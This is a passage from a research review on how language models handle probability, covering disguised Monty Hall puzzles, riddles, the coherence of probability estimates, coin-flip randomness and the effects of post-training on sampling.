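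The gap between 96% and 59% is even harder to interpret. Several of the 20 problems need long calculations, which a model can get wrong without having a misleading intuition. At least one other problem is ambiguous. A thief takes two plants from a greenhouse with 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob "saw that one of the two plants was a petunia". If Bob saw one particular plant, the other is equally likely to be a petunia or an orchid, which gives the official answer of 1/2. If he learned only that *at least one* is a petunia, the probability that both are petunias is 1/3 (1,275 of the 3,825 possible pairs). A model that answers 1/3 might have recalled a similar puzzle about boys and girls, or it might have read the sentence in the second way.

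Twenty is also a very small number of problems. If they were a random sample of counterintuitive problems, the margin of error on a score of 59% would be about 22 percentage points either way. Newer models may well do better, but the results of rerunning the same problems would be hard to interpret, because the solutions have been public since June 2026.

### The golden sheep

One of the disguised problems is unusually revealing because the remembered answer is wrong. In this version of Monty Hall, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants a particular "golden sheep" that a billionaire has lost and will pay well to get back. Only the contestant can tell it from the ordinary sheep. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do. It is the ordinary sheep. Should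 the contestant switch?

| Behind the chosen door | Chance before | Chance that the host shows the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

If the contestant has picked the golden sheep, the other doors hide the ordinary sheep and the car, so the host has to show the ordinary sheep. If the contestant has picked the car, the host shows either sheep with equal probability. By Bayes' rule,

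P(golden sheep | ordinary sheep shown) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 0 + 1/6) = 2/3.

Staying therefore wins two times in three, and switching wins only in the remaining third, when the contestant has picked the car. In the original game, the host always avoids the prize, so showing a goat doesn't change the odds that the first pick was right. Here he avoids only the car, so he might have revealed the golden sheep. Because he didn't, the sheep is more likely to be behind the contestant's door.

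Several models answered "switch", though Avena and colleagues do not say how many. People usually think the two closed doors are equally likely, which would lead them to choose "equivalent", another of the options. "Switch" is the answer to the original puzzle, so these models had probably matched the story to a text in their training data.

### Intuition or recall?

These failures could mean that models have something like human intuition and avoid its errors only in problems they recognise. The models could also be matching each new problem to a familiar text and failing when the match is bad. Avena and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and write that the models have inherited flawed ways of reasoning from their training data. Their results don't establish this, because the paper reports how often the models were wrong but not how often they gave the typical human answer. The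 study also didn't test people on the problems.

The researchers also tested how easily a suggestion misled the models. When they added a wrong answer that people typically give, the models' accuracy fell by 11% relative to their earlier scores. The drop was 7% when they also added a faulty argument they had written, and 34% when they instead used a wrong answer and explanation from another model. Reasoning did not clearly reduce these drops.

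The models' own mistakes were far more persuasive than typical human mistakes, though one might expect the human ones to be especially persuasive if the models shared human intuitions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Avena and colleagues took each model mistake from the best-scoring model that had got the problem wrong, so a good model had already found it convincing.

Riddles provide more direct evidence. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 well-known riddles and altered versions without the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The models solved 85% of the originals and 51% of the altered riddles, while 100 people solved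 51% and 81%, respectively.

Fascendini and colleagues also checked which riddles the models could complete nearly word for word from the first 40% of the text. When a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version. A general, human-like intuition would not easily explain this pattern. However, the models were tested with no reasoning mode turned on, and riddles are not probability problems. The researchers also excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, and someone who knows the horse riddle may well fall for the altered version too.

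Recall therefore explains the golden sheep and the riddles better, but it doesn't explain every error. Jhang cites a 2024 study in which models made fewer conjunction errors on a modified Linda problem when researchers replaced the words that trigger the error with meaningless strings. This suggests the errors came partly from the association between the description and the detail, as they seem to in people. Jev's conjunction errors may have a similar source, since many occurred in new scenarios it could not have memorised.

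The golden sheep problem could help separate the two explanations because each predicts a different wrong answer. Human-like intuition leads to "equivalent" and recall leads to "switch", but the correct answer is "stay". Researchers could give the problem to models, people who know Monty Hall, and people who don't, then compare how often each group gives each answer.

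## Do a model's own probability estimates agree with each other?

A probability estimate for a one-off event is hard to check against the outcome, but it can be checked against the model's other estimates. If a model estimates a 20% chance that a bank will fail and a 25% chance that the bank will fail and interest rates will also rise, at least one estimate is wrong, whatever happens to the bank. Estimates are *coherent* when together they obey the rules of probability.

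One such rule covers any two events A and B:

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

The probabilities of two events should add up to the same total as the probability that both happen plus the probability that at least one happens. Both sums count a case twice if both events happen and once if only one does. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow 40%, strong wind 30%, both together 20%, and at least one of them 60%. The first sum is 70% and the second is 80%, so the estimates are inconsistent. A test for the conjunction fallacy would not detect this, because the model correctly gives "both" a lower probability than either event alone.

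The *law of total probability* splits a question into cases z, exactly one of which must be true:

P(X) = sum over all z of P(z) × P(X given z).

If the chance of rain is 30%, and an outdoor concert has a 60% chance of being cancelled in rain and a 10% chance in dry weather, the overall chance of cancellation is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%. If a model gives those three probabilities but answers 35% when asked directly for the overall chance of cancellation, its estimates are inconsistent by 10 percentage points.

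If a model's probability estimates are incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever the outcome. For example, if a model gives a coin a 70% chance of heads and a 50% chance of tails, changing these to 60% and 40% lowers the error from 0.34 to 0.32 if the coin lands heads, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it lands tails. Zhu and Griffiths note in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) that this has been proved in general. Coherent estimates can still be wrong, as 60% and 40% would be for a fair coin.

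### The human pattern in older models

Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England, such as "rainy" and "cold", and the rest were about developments such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. The models had to answer with only a number, so they could not write out any reasoning. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into eight probability identities.

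People's errors depend on how many probabilities stand on each side. With two on each side, as in the first rule above, the errors cancel on average. They don't cancel in

P(A) + P(B and not A) = P(A or B),

where people's estimates on the left add up to too much. When one side has two more terms than the other, the excess is about twice as large. All four models showed this pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

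A respondent who always answered 50% would produce the same pattern. The first rule would balance, the one just given would be off by 50 points, and an identity with three terms on one side and one on the other would be off by 100 points. Nobody answers 50% to everything, but the comparison shows that the identities detect a pull towards the middle of the scale.

Zhu and Griffiths also repeated each question five times. The models' answers varied most when they averaged near 50% and least when they averaged near 0% or 100%. People's answers follow the same pattern, but this is weaker evidence of a shared cause, since answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

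### Noise or a prior?

Psychologists have two leading explanations for the pull. Costello and Watts proposed *probability theory plus noise* in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012). On their account, people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting how many fit, but they sometimes misread an example. If the true share is θ and the chance of a misreading is d, the average estimate is

θ × (1 − d) + (1 − θ) × d = (1 − 2d) × θ + d.

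The *Bayesian sampler*, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater introduced in 2020, assumes no misreadings. People imagine or recall N examples, then adjust the result because N is small. They behave as if they had also seen β examples that fit and β that don't. The average estimate is

N / (N + 2β) × θ + β / (N + 2β).

When β is 1, this adjustment is the same as the rule (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) for predicting a coin of unknown bias. With ten examples, true probabilities of 30%, 40% and 70% become estimates of 33.3%, 41.7% and 66.7%. The first two estimates should add up to the third, but they add up to 75%.

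The formulas are the same if d equals β/(N + 2β), so we can't distinguish the two explanations from average answers alone. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't distinguish the two either. They prefer the Bayesian sampler because predicting the next word can be described as a form of Bayesian inference. That argument assumes the order of the data doesn't matter, which they concede is not strictly true of tokens.

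Fitting either formula to a model's answers therefore measures how strongly they are pulled towards 50%, which lets researchers compare the size of this error in models and people. A good fit does not show that the model recalls examples, misreads them or holds a prior. The formulas could fit equally well if the model had learned to give cautious numbers from cautious writers, or if it gave answers closer to 50% when unsure.

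Both explanations can produce conjunction fallacies by chance. Suppose B has a true probability of 30%, "A and B" has 27%, and a person estimates each from a separate set of ten examples. The estimate for "A and B" will be higher about a third of the time. But chance variation can't push the rate above one half, so it can't account for the Linda problem, where 82% of students erred when they rated each statement separately. To explain such cases, both explanations need an extra assumption, such as fewer examples or more noise for combined events.

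### Current models, one question per call

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on the law of total probability. The cases were facts the model had to infer from records, such as whether a news source is careful or careless. Potash asked for each probability in a separate call, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Vigoum Gazette, says it won't. Given everything in the prompt, the Gazette has a 25.8% chance of being a careful source. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so

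0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the figure implied by its own other answers, using log-odds:

residual = log(odds of the direct answer) − log(odds of the implied answer).

If a model gave 40% when asked directly but got the other numbers right, its residual would be about +0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points. The log scale gives more weight to changes in small probabilities, since moving from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds.

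A residual can come from a real contradiction or from answers that change with the wording. Potash therefore asked some items in three wordings. Residuals of +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 average zero and suggest instability, while +0.3, +0.4 and +0.2 suggest a contradiction that survives rewording. An average of three wordings still contains some noise, so Potash subtracted it:

persistent incoherence² = average of (mean residual per item)² − (rewording noise)² / 3.

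All figures in the table are in log-odds. The mean residual uses absolute values. The lean is signed, and is positive when direct answers tend to be higher than the implied ones.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | +0.08 |
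| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | +0.14 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted themselves by less than 2 percentage points on average, and the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but more of Gemini's seems to persist when the question is reworded. Averaging several answers from GLM would probably remove much of its incoherence, whereas Gemini would still give contradictory answers. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items but consistently off on a few, which count heavily because the measure of persistent incoherence squares each error.

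The persistent figures are much less certain than the mean residuals because they are based on only 83 comparisons. The 95% intervals exclude zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The interval for Opus's estimate of 0.00 reaches 0.14, so Opus may be no more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

The models made almost no errors when a synthetic problem stated every number, which fits their good results on plainly stated base-rate problems. They did worst on claims with several parts that all had to be true, when the prompt described the sources' reliability only in words such as "almost always correct". The mean residual on these problems was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini, but 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Words alone were not the main difficulty, since six of the seven models had a mean residual of 0.11 or less on machine faults that were also described in words.

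Models' estimates were not more coherent when they reasoned more. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer, Opus about 500, and DeepSeek 16,900. These models differ in many other ways, but Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model. The estimates were neither more nor less coherent with the wording that led to more reasoning.

Larger residuals went with larger errors. In every model, answers with residuals above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as those with residuals of at most 0.1. Part of this is unavoidable, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large residual also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. On items with large residuals, Gemini's implied answer was usually better than its direct one, while Haiku's direct answer was usually better.

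### Are these errors human?

Potash found that the persistent errors mostly varied from item to item, with no consistent direction shared by all the models. Potash takes this as a sign that the errors come from each model's training and not from a common rule of thumb. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a human-like bias towards 50% would not produce errors in a consistent direction on this test either.

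The textile plant shows why. Applying the pull from the earlier example, with ten examples and β equal to 1, to each correct probability makes the direct answer 33.9% and the implied answer 33.0%. If the two conditional probabilities were swapped, so that closure was likelier when the Gazette was careful, the direct answer would be 0.9 points *below* the implied one. Because the direction of the error depends on the item, its size is a better argument against a human-like pull. The 0.9 points here is only 0.04 in log-odds, far less than the persistent incoherence of Haiku or Gemini.

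The claims with several parts allow a more direct comparison with people, who tend to overrate conjunctions relative to their parts. Haiku and DeepSeek also overrated them, by up to 0.22 and 0.19 depending on whether the prompt gave numbers or words. Gemini underrated them by 0.32 when the prompt used words, which is the opposite of the human error. Potash did not give the items to people, so there are no human figures for these items.

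### Asking separately and asking together

When a model estimates related probabilities in separate calls, it can't compare its answers to catch contradictions. Jhang measured how much this matters, using 20 character sketches, each paired with a fitting statement A and a less likely statement B. One sketch describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a field guide and keeps a list of the birds he has seen. Statement A is that he belongs to a birdwatching club, and B is that he drives a long-haul truck. The models estimated the probabilities of A, B, "B and A" and "B or A", either in four separate calls or together in one.

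The table shows the average estimate for "B and A" minus the estimate for B, in percentage points. If a model's estimates are coherent, this difference can't be positive.

| Model | Separate calls | One call | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | +0.1 | −3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −1.1 | −4.5 | 3.3 |
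| gpt-oss-120b | +9.6 | −7.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | +13.0 | −2.8 | 15.8 |

In the first four rows, the models on average rated the combination below B or almost level with it even in separate calls, and asking for everything at once widened the gap. The differences of 2.3 to 3.4 points therefore don't measure how often these models committed the conjunction fallacy. All four were also below the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as large enough to matter.

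The last two rows show a real conjunction error. In separate calls, both models rated the combination well above B *on average*, which neither random variation nor an equal pull on every estimate can explain. gpt-oss-120b made this error even though it had solved Jhang's Bayesian stories almost perfectly. It could calculate with numbers a story supplied, but it overrated a well-fitting detail when it had to estimate the numbers itself.

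A single call may help because the model sees the related statements together, which makes the rule easier to notice, or because it writes each number with the previous ones in view. Jhang's design can't separate these explanations. People's errors also depend on order. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) reviewed 60 experimental conditions and counted seven with large average conjunction errors when people rated the combination first, and five when they rated it last. This small difference fits the idea that people stay consistent more easily after rating the parts.

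Imannezhad and colleagues used a procedure between these two extremes. GPT-5 answered the 78 election questions one at a time and could see only its seven most recent answers. It made conjunction errors in 18.8% of judgements, a much lower rate than people's. In a version about the 2028 election, the rate was lower still, at 12.9%, so knowing the 2020 result does not explain why GPT-5 made so few errors.

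Their study also contains a good test for a pull towards 50%. Two candidates and two states give four possible combinations of winners, whose probabilities should total 100%. With the pull from the earlier example, they would total about 117%. GPT-5's totals missed 100% by an average of 0.1 points, so its answers showed almost no such pull, though seeing its recent answers may have helped. People's totals missed by an average of 125 points. Since a total can't fall more than 100 points short, some must have been well above 200%, which is more than four answers of 50% would give.

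GPT-5's remaining errors also followed a different pattern from people's. Personas that made larger conjunction errors also made larger errors with "or", rating "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts. The correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.03 among people. Imannezhad and colleagues connect this to an early quantum model of judgement, in which people consider the likelier event first, but they caution that the low error rates could have produced the correlation.

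The addition rule suggests a simpler explanation. If a set of estimates obeys it, then

P(A and B) − P(B) = P(A) − P(A or B),

so an "and" estimate that is 3 points above B comes with an "or" estimate that is 3 points below A. A model that kept to this rule while getting the combination wrong would make both errors together and by the same amount. GPT-5's nearly equal error rates, 18.8% for "and" and 18.7% for "or", are consistent with this. People's rates are nearly equal as well, but the people who make one error are no more likely than others to make the other.

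## Where do these errors come from?

A model might alternate too often because it learned from text written by people who do, or because its later training favoured answers that look random. It might also encode the right probabilities but have no reliable way to sample from them. All three explanations could be partly true, but they make different predictions. If the errors come from human text, base models should already make them. If post-training causes the errors, base models should make fewer of them than the assistants built from them. If the fault is in sampling, models should describe distributions well even when they sample badly.

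### Searching the training text

Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched samples from four collections of text for written-out coin flips, in strings of at least ten Hs and Ts. They found none in 500,000 web pages, two in a million documents from Dolma, an open collection of training text, and 13 in 115,000 documents from a statistics forum. For 500,000 Wikipedia documents, they report none in one part of the paper and two in another. The forum sequences alternated 58% of the time, about as often as people's do, but they contain only 161 flips.

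Shorter strings of Hs and Ts are common, but few have anything to do with coins. Of 2,202 Dolma documents that contained such strings, about 65% were computer code, and none mentioned coin flips near the string. In six large collections, an H was followed by another H 62% to 81% of the time, while a T was followed by either letter about equally often. A sequence with these frequencies would alternate only 27% to 46% of the time. A model that had copied these letter patterns would produce too many repeats for a fair coin.

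The search makes direct copying unlikely but does not rule it out. At two sequences per million documents, a billion documents would contain about 2,000, and a model might learn something from that many. The search also could not find invented lottery numbers or strings of 0s and 1s, and OpenAI and Meta do not publish the text they train on.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested for memorised sequences more directly in a second experiment. They had five models write 50 sequences each, cut each sequence off after 4 or 10 flips, and asked the same model to continue it. A model reciting a stored sequence should continue it the same way. The continuations matched the originals at only 46% to 54% of positions, about what chance would give, and none matched completely. Llama 3's fixed HTHH opening is the one clear exception, and its source is still unknown.

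The continuations resembled the originals in how often they used HH, HT, TH and TT. Van Koevering and Kleinberg take this as a sign that models pick up the statistics of the opening and continue them. But the same model wrote both versions, so a fixed 65% switching rate would produce the same resemblance. Giving the models openings with unusually many or few switches would be a better test.

### Is there a general idea of randomness?

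If models did not memorise coin flips, they may have learned a broader idea of what randomness looks like. Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested this by describing the same task in eight ways, including coin flips, odd and even die rolls, a random walk, a pseudorandom bitstring and the assignment of patients to a treatment or control group. All six models alternated more than half the time in every version. This is consistent with a broader idea of randomness, but every prompt required the letters H and T, so the models may instead have a habit tied to those letters.

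The patient version produced the most alternation in every model, from 66% to 80%. Binary sequences in the forum's clinical documents alternated only 33% of the time, so the models were not copying those. Van Koevering and Kleinberg suspect the language of trial design, such as "block randomization", in which researchers assign patients in small groups with equal numbers in each arm. In blocks of four, neighbours within a block differ with probability 2/3 and neighbours across a boundary with probability 1/2, so the expected alternation rate is

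(3 × 2/3 + 1/2) / 4 = 62.5%.

In blocks of two, it is 75%. A model that imitated this procedure would alternate a lot without having any false belief about chance.

The letter patterns in the text collections may explain why the small Llama models alternated only 38% of the time when they wrote the letters without spaces. That rate is within the range the patterns imply, but the match could be a coincidence. GPT-4 still alternated 60% of the time in the same format.

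Another possible reason is that, without separators between flips, a model can write several flips as one token, such as "HT". Van Koevering and Kleinberg blocked these combined tokens in Llama 3.1, found no clear change (0.624 before, 0.640 after), and concluded that the tokens aren't responsible for the model's behaviour. But the model wasn't using combined tokens in this test even before they were blocked, so the result is weak evidence either way.

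Van Koevering and Kleinberg also used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the next flip from a model's internal activity, on four models. The probes were right 61% to 89% of the time, and about as accurate at the first layer as at the last. They conclude that the models encode the bias early. But the first layer mostly contains information about the latest token, which here is the last flip. If a model alternates 65% of the time, guessing the opposite of the last flip is right 65% of the time, so the early probes may have detected little more than that flip.

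A second technique, the *logit lens*, converts the activity at each layer into a prediction of the next token. These predictions became accurate only in roughly the last quarter of the layers. This suggests that the preference for a particular letter forms late in the network, but it doesn't show where the model learned that preference.

The probabilities for the next flip are harder to explain by one shared misconception. GPT-4 gave heads a probability of 0.1% after one head and also after four. Llama 3 gave heads 49% after one head and 74% after four. Gemma 2 gave heads 27% after four heads, which looks like the gambler's fallacy, but it gave heads 21% after four tails, when the fallacy predicts more than 50%. If these models learned a general idea of randomness from human writing, they apply it very differently from one another.

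All the models in these experiments had been through post-training, so even a general idea of randomness need not have come from pretraining.

### Before and after post-training

Three studies compare base models with their post-trained versions. Jang and colleagues asked for draws from five distributions, including a fair coin and a 70/30 split. Gu and colleagues recorded the probabilities that models gave to each digit from 0 to 9, with reasoning turned off. Ansari calculated exact probabilities for whole numbers in several ranges. The table shows the total-variation distance from the requested distribution; the distances for digits are calculated from Gu and colleagues' probabilities.

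| Model | Task | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Five distributions | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | Five distributions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Five distributions | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Digit, 0 to 9 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Digit, 0 to 9 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Number, 1 to 30 | 0.14 | 0.97 |

Ansari found a difference in the same direction in all 15 pairs with usable answers. But the base models sample poorly. All three that Jang and colleagues tested missed the two hardest distributions by at least 0.30.

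The results for digits are hard to explain as simple imitation of people. The two base models spread their answers over the ten digits more evenly than people do, whose answers are at least 0.18 from an even spread. One possible reason is that much of the text that follows a request for a random number comes from software that actually drew one, so a base model imitating that text would be imitating a random number generator.

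The comparisons have a weakness, which is that base models usually need examples in the prompt to understand the task. Jang and colleagues gave theirs three worked examples and gave the post-trained models none. To check whether this mattered, they held the prompt fixed and changed only the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

weights = base weights + α × (post-trained weights − base weights).

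This is the base model at α = 0 and the post-trained model at α = 1. As α rose from 0 to 1, the average distance increased from 0.198 to 0.459 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.236 to 0.317 for OLMo-2, where the update covered only the first stage of post-training. Raising α further to 1.25 increased the distances to 0.519 for Qwen2.5 and 0.410 for OLMo-2. The models at α = 1.25 did not come from training, so some of that last increase could be general damage. But the rise up to α = 1 is good evidence that post-training itself makes sampling worse.

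Training on more text does not seem to have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and was trained on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

Jang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2, whose developers released a version after every stage:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Distance |
|---|---|---|
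| Base model | Ordinary text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 0.321 |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

The first two stages account for most of the increase. Each stage builds on the one before, so the figures don't show what any stage would do alone. Mistral's model got worse after supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so reinforcement learning from human feedback can't be the only cause.

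### Why would training on good answers make sampling worse?

Suppose a rater sees a request for a random digit and the answer 7. Nothing is wrong with that answer. The error is only visible after the model has answered 7 a hundred times, and training that scores answers one at a time doesn't measure this repetition.

Even a slight preference for 7 can then have a large effect. A common form of post-training maximises the reward r while penalising the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. The best solution is

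new probability of x ∝ base probability of x × exp(r(x) / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Say the base model gives 7 a probability of 12% and the other nine digits share the remaining 88%. If 7 earns one point more than the others and β is 0.25, its weight is multiplied by e⁴, or about 55, and its new probability is 88%. With no penalty at all, the best policy would be to answer 7 every time.

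Raters may well have such preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour answers that already have a high probability under the base model, even among equally correct ones. If the reward rises with the logarithm of an answer's base probability, the formula above has the same effect as lowering the temperature, which shifts probability from the less likely answers to the most likely ones.

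This sharpening can't be the whole explanation, because it would keep the base model's ranking. OLMo 3's base model slightly preferred 4 to 3 (13.6% against 13.2%), but the post-trained version gave 3 a probability of 69% and 4 only 4%. Ansari found a clearer case in larger ranges, where base models chose multiples of 10 at 92% to 112% of the rate expected from uniform choice, while post-trained models chose them at no more than 12% of that rate. Sharpening would not make models avoid multiples of 10 if the base models didn't already do so. By contrast, the base models already avoided the first and last numbers in a range, and post-training strengthened that tendency.

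Training does not have to narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can bring a model closer to a target by making its answers more or less varied, depending on the model and data. The mix of training examples seems to matter a great deal. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks such as summarising, coding and story writing. They generated 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

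Fine-tuning on reasoning examples from only two other models removed 62% of the base model's variety. A later version, fine-tuned on answers from broader sources, had 38% less variety than the base model after fine-tuning, and preference optimisation then removed another 23 percentage points. When the developers instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it kept 93% of its variety. So rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily destroy variety, though a model that writes varied summaries may still not produce fair coin flips.

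*UnpredictaBench* (2026) offers some evidence in the other direction. In its three comparisons of base and post-trained models, the post-trained models matched the requested distributions slightly better on one statistical test, although their answers were mostly less varied. The base models sometimes gave values outside the permitted range. Post-training may therefore help when the request is hard to understand, but hurt when the request is simple and the difficulty is in sampling from the distribution.

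### Numbers, games and poems

West and Potts tested whether the loss of randomness extends to other tasks. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and first collected 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10 from each. The base models already mildly favoured 7. Every post-trained version deviated far more from an even spread, and Meta's own post-trained version answered 7 most of the time. The larger models deviated more than the smaller ones, even among the base models.

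They then had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities before each move and play whatever would beat its most likely choice. A perfectly random player would win as often as it lost. In a second game, the model hid in one of several places and the program searched one of them. A random player's share of wins in this game would exceed its share of losses by 71 percentage points. The table shows the share of wins minus the share of losses, in percentage points.

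| | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 0 | +71 |
| Base, 8B | −22 | +34 |
| Post-trained, 8B | −25 to −40 | −13 to −55 |
| Base, 70B | −15 | +51 |
| Post-trained, 70B | −21 to −50 | +6 to −38 |

The base models did better than the post-trained models in both games but were still easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, they typically gave their most likely move a probability of about 50%, compared with 33% for a random player. Some post-trained models were almost completely predictable in certain rounds. These models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which West and Potts compare to people growing confident after a good result. West and Potts didn't test people, so they can compare only the direction of the effect, not its size.

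In the last task, the 70-billion-parameter base model and two post-trained versions wrote four-line poems on everyday topics. People recruited online compared the poems in pairs, and West and Potts used these comparisons to pick the most original, most pleasant and best-liked poem on each of four topics. The base model's poem was the most original on all four topics, the best-liked on one and the most pleasant on none. Across the poems, pleasantness had a modest correlation with preference (0.34), while originality had almost none (−0.08). The contest was small, and a poem is not a random draw, but the result shows how training on people's preferences could reduce unusual answers without anyone intending to make the model predictable.

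### From knowledge to choice

A model's probabilities can produce nearly fair draws. In Ansari's tests, the OLMo-2 7B base model came within 0.06 of an even spread.

But if the probabilities are wrong, separate calls repeat the mistake, because no call has access to the others' answers. Changing the temperature can't help much either if one answer is far ahead, as it was in GPT-4o's 70/30 choice. Stating the percentages can create such a lead. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose among five options, the scores of its top two were tied when the percentages were left out and more than 16 points apart when they were stated.

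When a model reasons in writing, it chooses its answer during the reasoning. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) prints the reasoning of a model picking a random number from 1 to 100. The model considers 45 because some records play at 45 rpm, then 56, then 73 as a page number, then 7 because it is lucky, and settles on 43. After that, temperature can change the answer very little, which is why Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off when they measured the probabilities of the digits.

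A model samples many tokens while reasoning, which could in principle make its answer more random, because a different word early on might lead to a different number. But the choice would be fair only if the different paths led to each number equally often, and ordinary training doesn't encourage that. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning in OLMo 3, the answers became less accurate but generally no more varied.

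The gap between describing and sampling exists before post-training, and post-training widens it. When Jang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for lists of 20 values in the right proportions, the average distance from the target distribution was 0.08 for the base model and 0.06 for the post-trained one. For single draws, the distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 after post-training. Post-training made the model's single draws less accurate without reducing its knowledge of the distributions, which may have improved slightly.

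### Matching causes to errors

Imitation is a better explanation for the preference for heads than for the other errors, because the small base models that Gupta and colleagues tested already had this preference. But it doesn't fit perfectly, since most models don't respond as people do when the prompt names tails first.

Post-training is a better fit for models' favourite numbers. Base models mildly prefer 7, but models give near-certain answers and avoid round numbers only after post-training. A model can also state a 70/30 split and then choose the same option every time, which fits the third explanation, with post-training making the problem worse.

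The origin of over-alternation is less clear. In West and Potts's lists of ten numbers, the base models repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance, while the post-trained versions usually repeated none. If coin flips work the same way, models may learn from human writing that random sequences look mixed, but over-alternate only once post-training rewards answers that look right. Van Koevering and Kleinberg did not compare base and post-trained models on coin flips, so this is a guess.

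Errors in reasoning may have a different origin from errors in random choice. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and then measured 32 biases, such as framing and anchoring. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

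The groups were only loosely separated, however. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Itzhak and colleagues report detailed scores before and after fine-tuning for three biases. The base models showed almost none of these biases, and most became much stronger with fine-tuning. Pretraining may therefore determine which biases a model is prone to, and fine-tuning may make them appear. Solutions memorised from the training text also influence models' answers to famous probability puzzles.

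Even an error that first appears in post-training could come from people, since people write some of the example answers and rate others. But developers also use answers from other models, as they did for OLMo 3, so an error could pass from one model to the next with no person involved at that stage. OLMo 3's post-training data is public, so researchers could search it for requests for random numbers, tally the answers and check whether people or models wrote them.

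## Can a model follow a strategy that requires randomness?

In some situations the best policy is to act at random, and a model that can't do so will perform badly even if its reasoning is sound. Most of these situations involve an opponent who learns. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses to anyone who notices. Choosing each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Similarly, tax authorities audit at random because people who knew the schedule could cheat between audits. A plan that chooses among actions with set probabilities is a *mixed strategy*. Two players are in a *Nash equilibrium* if each one's strategy is a best reply to the other's, and in rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium is mixed.

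Randomness can also help when there is no opponent. For example, someone still learning which of several options is best can benefit from occasionally trying one that looks worse.

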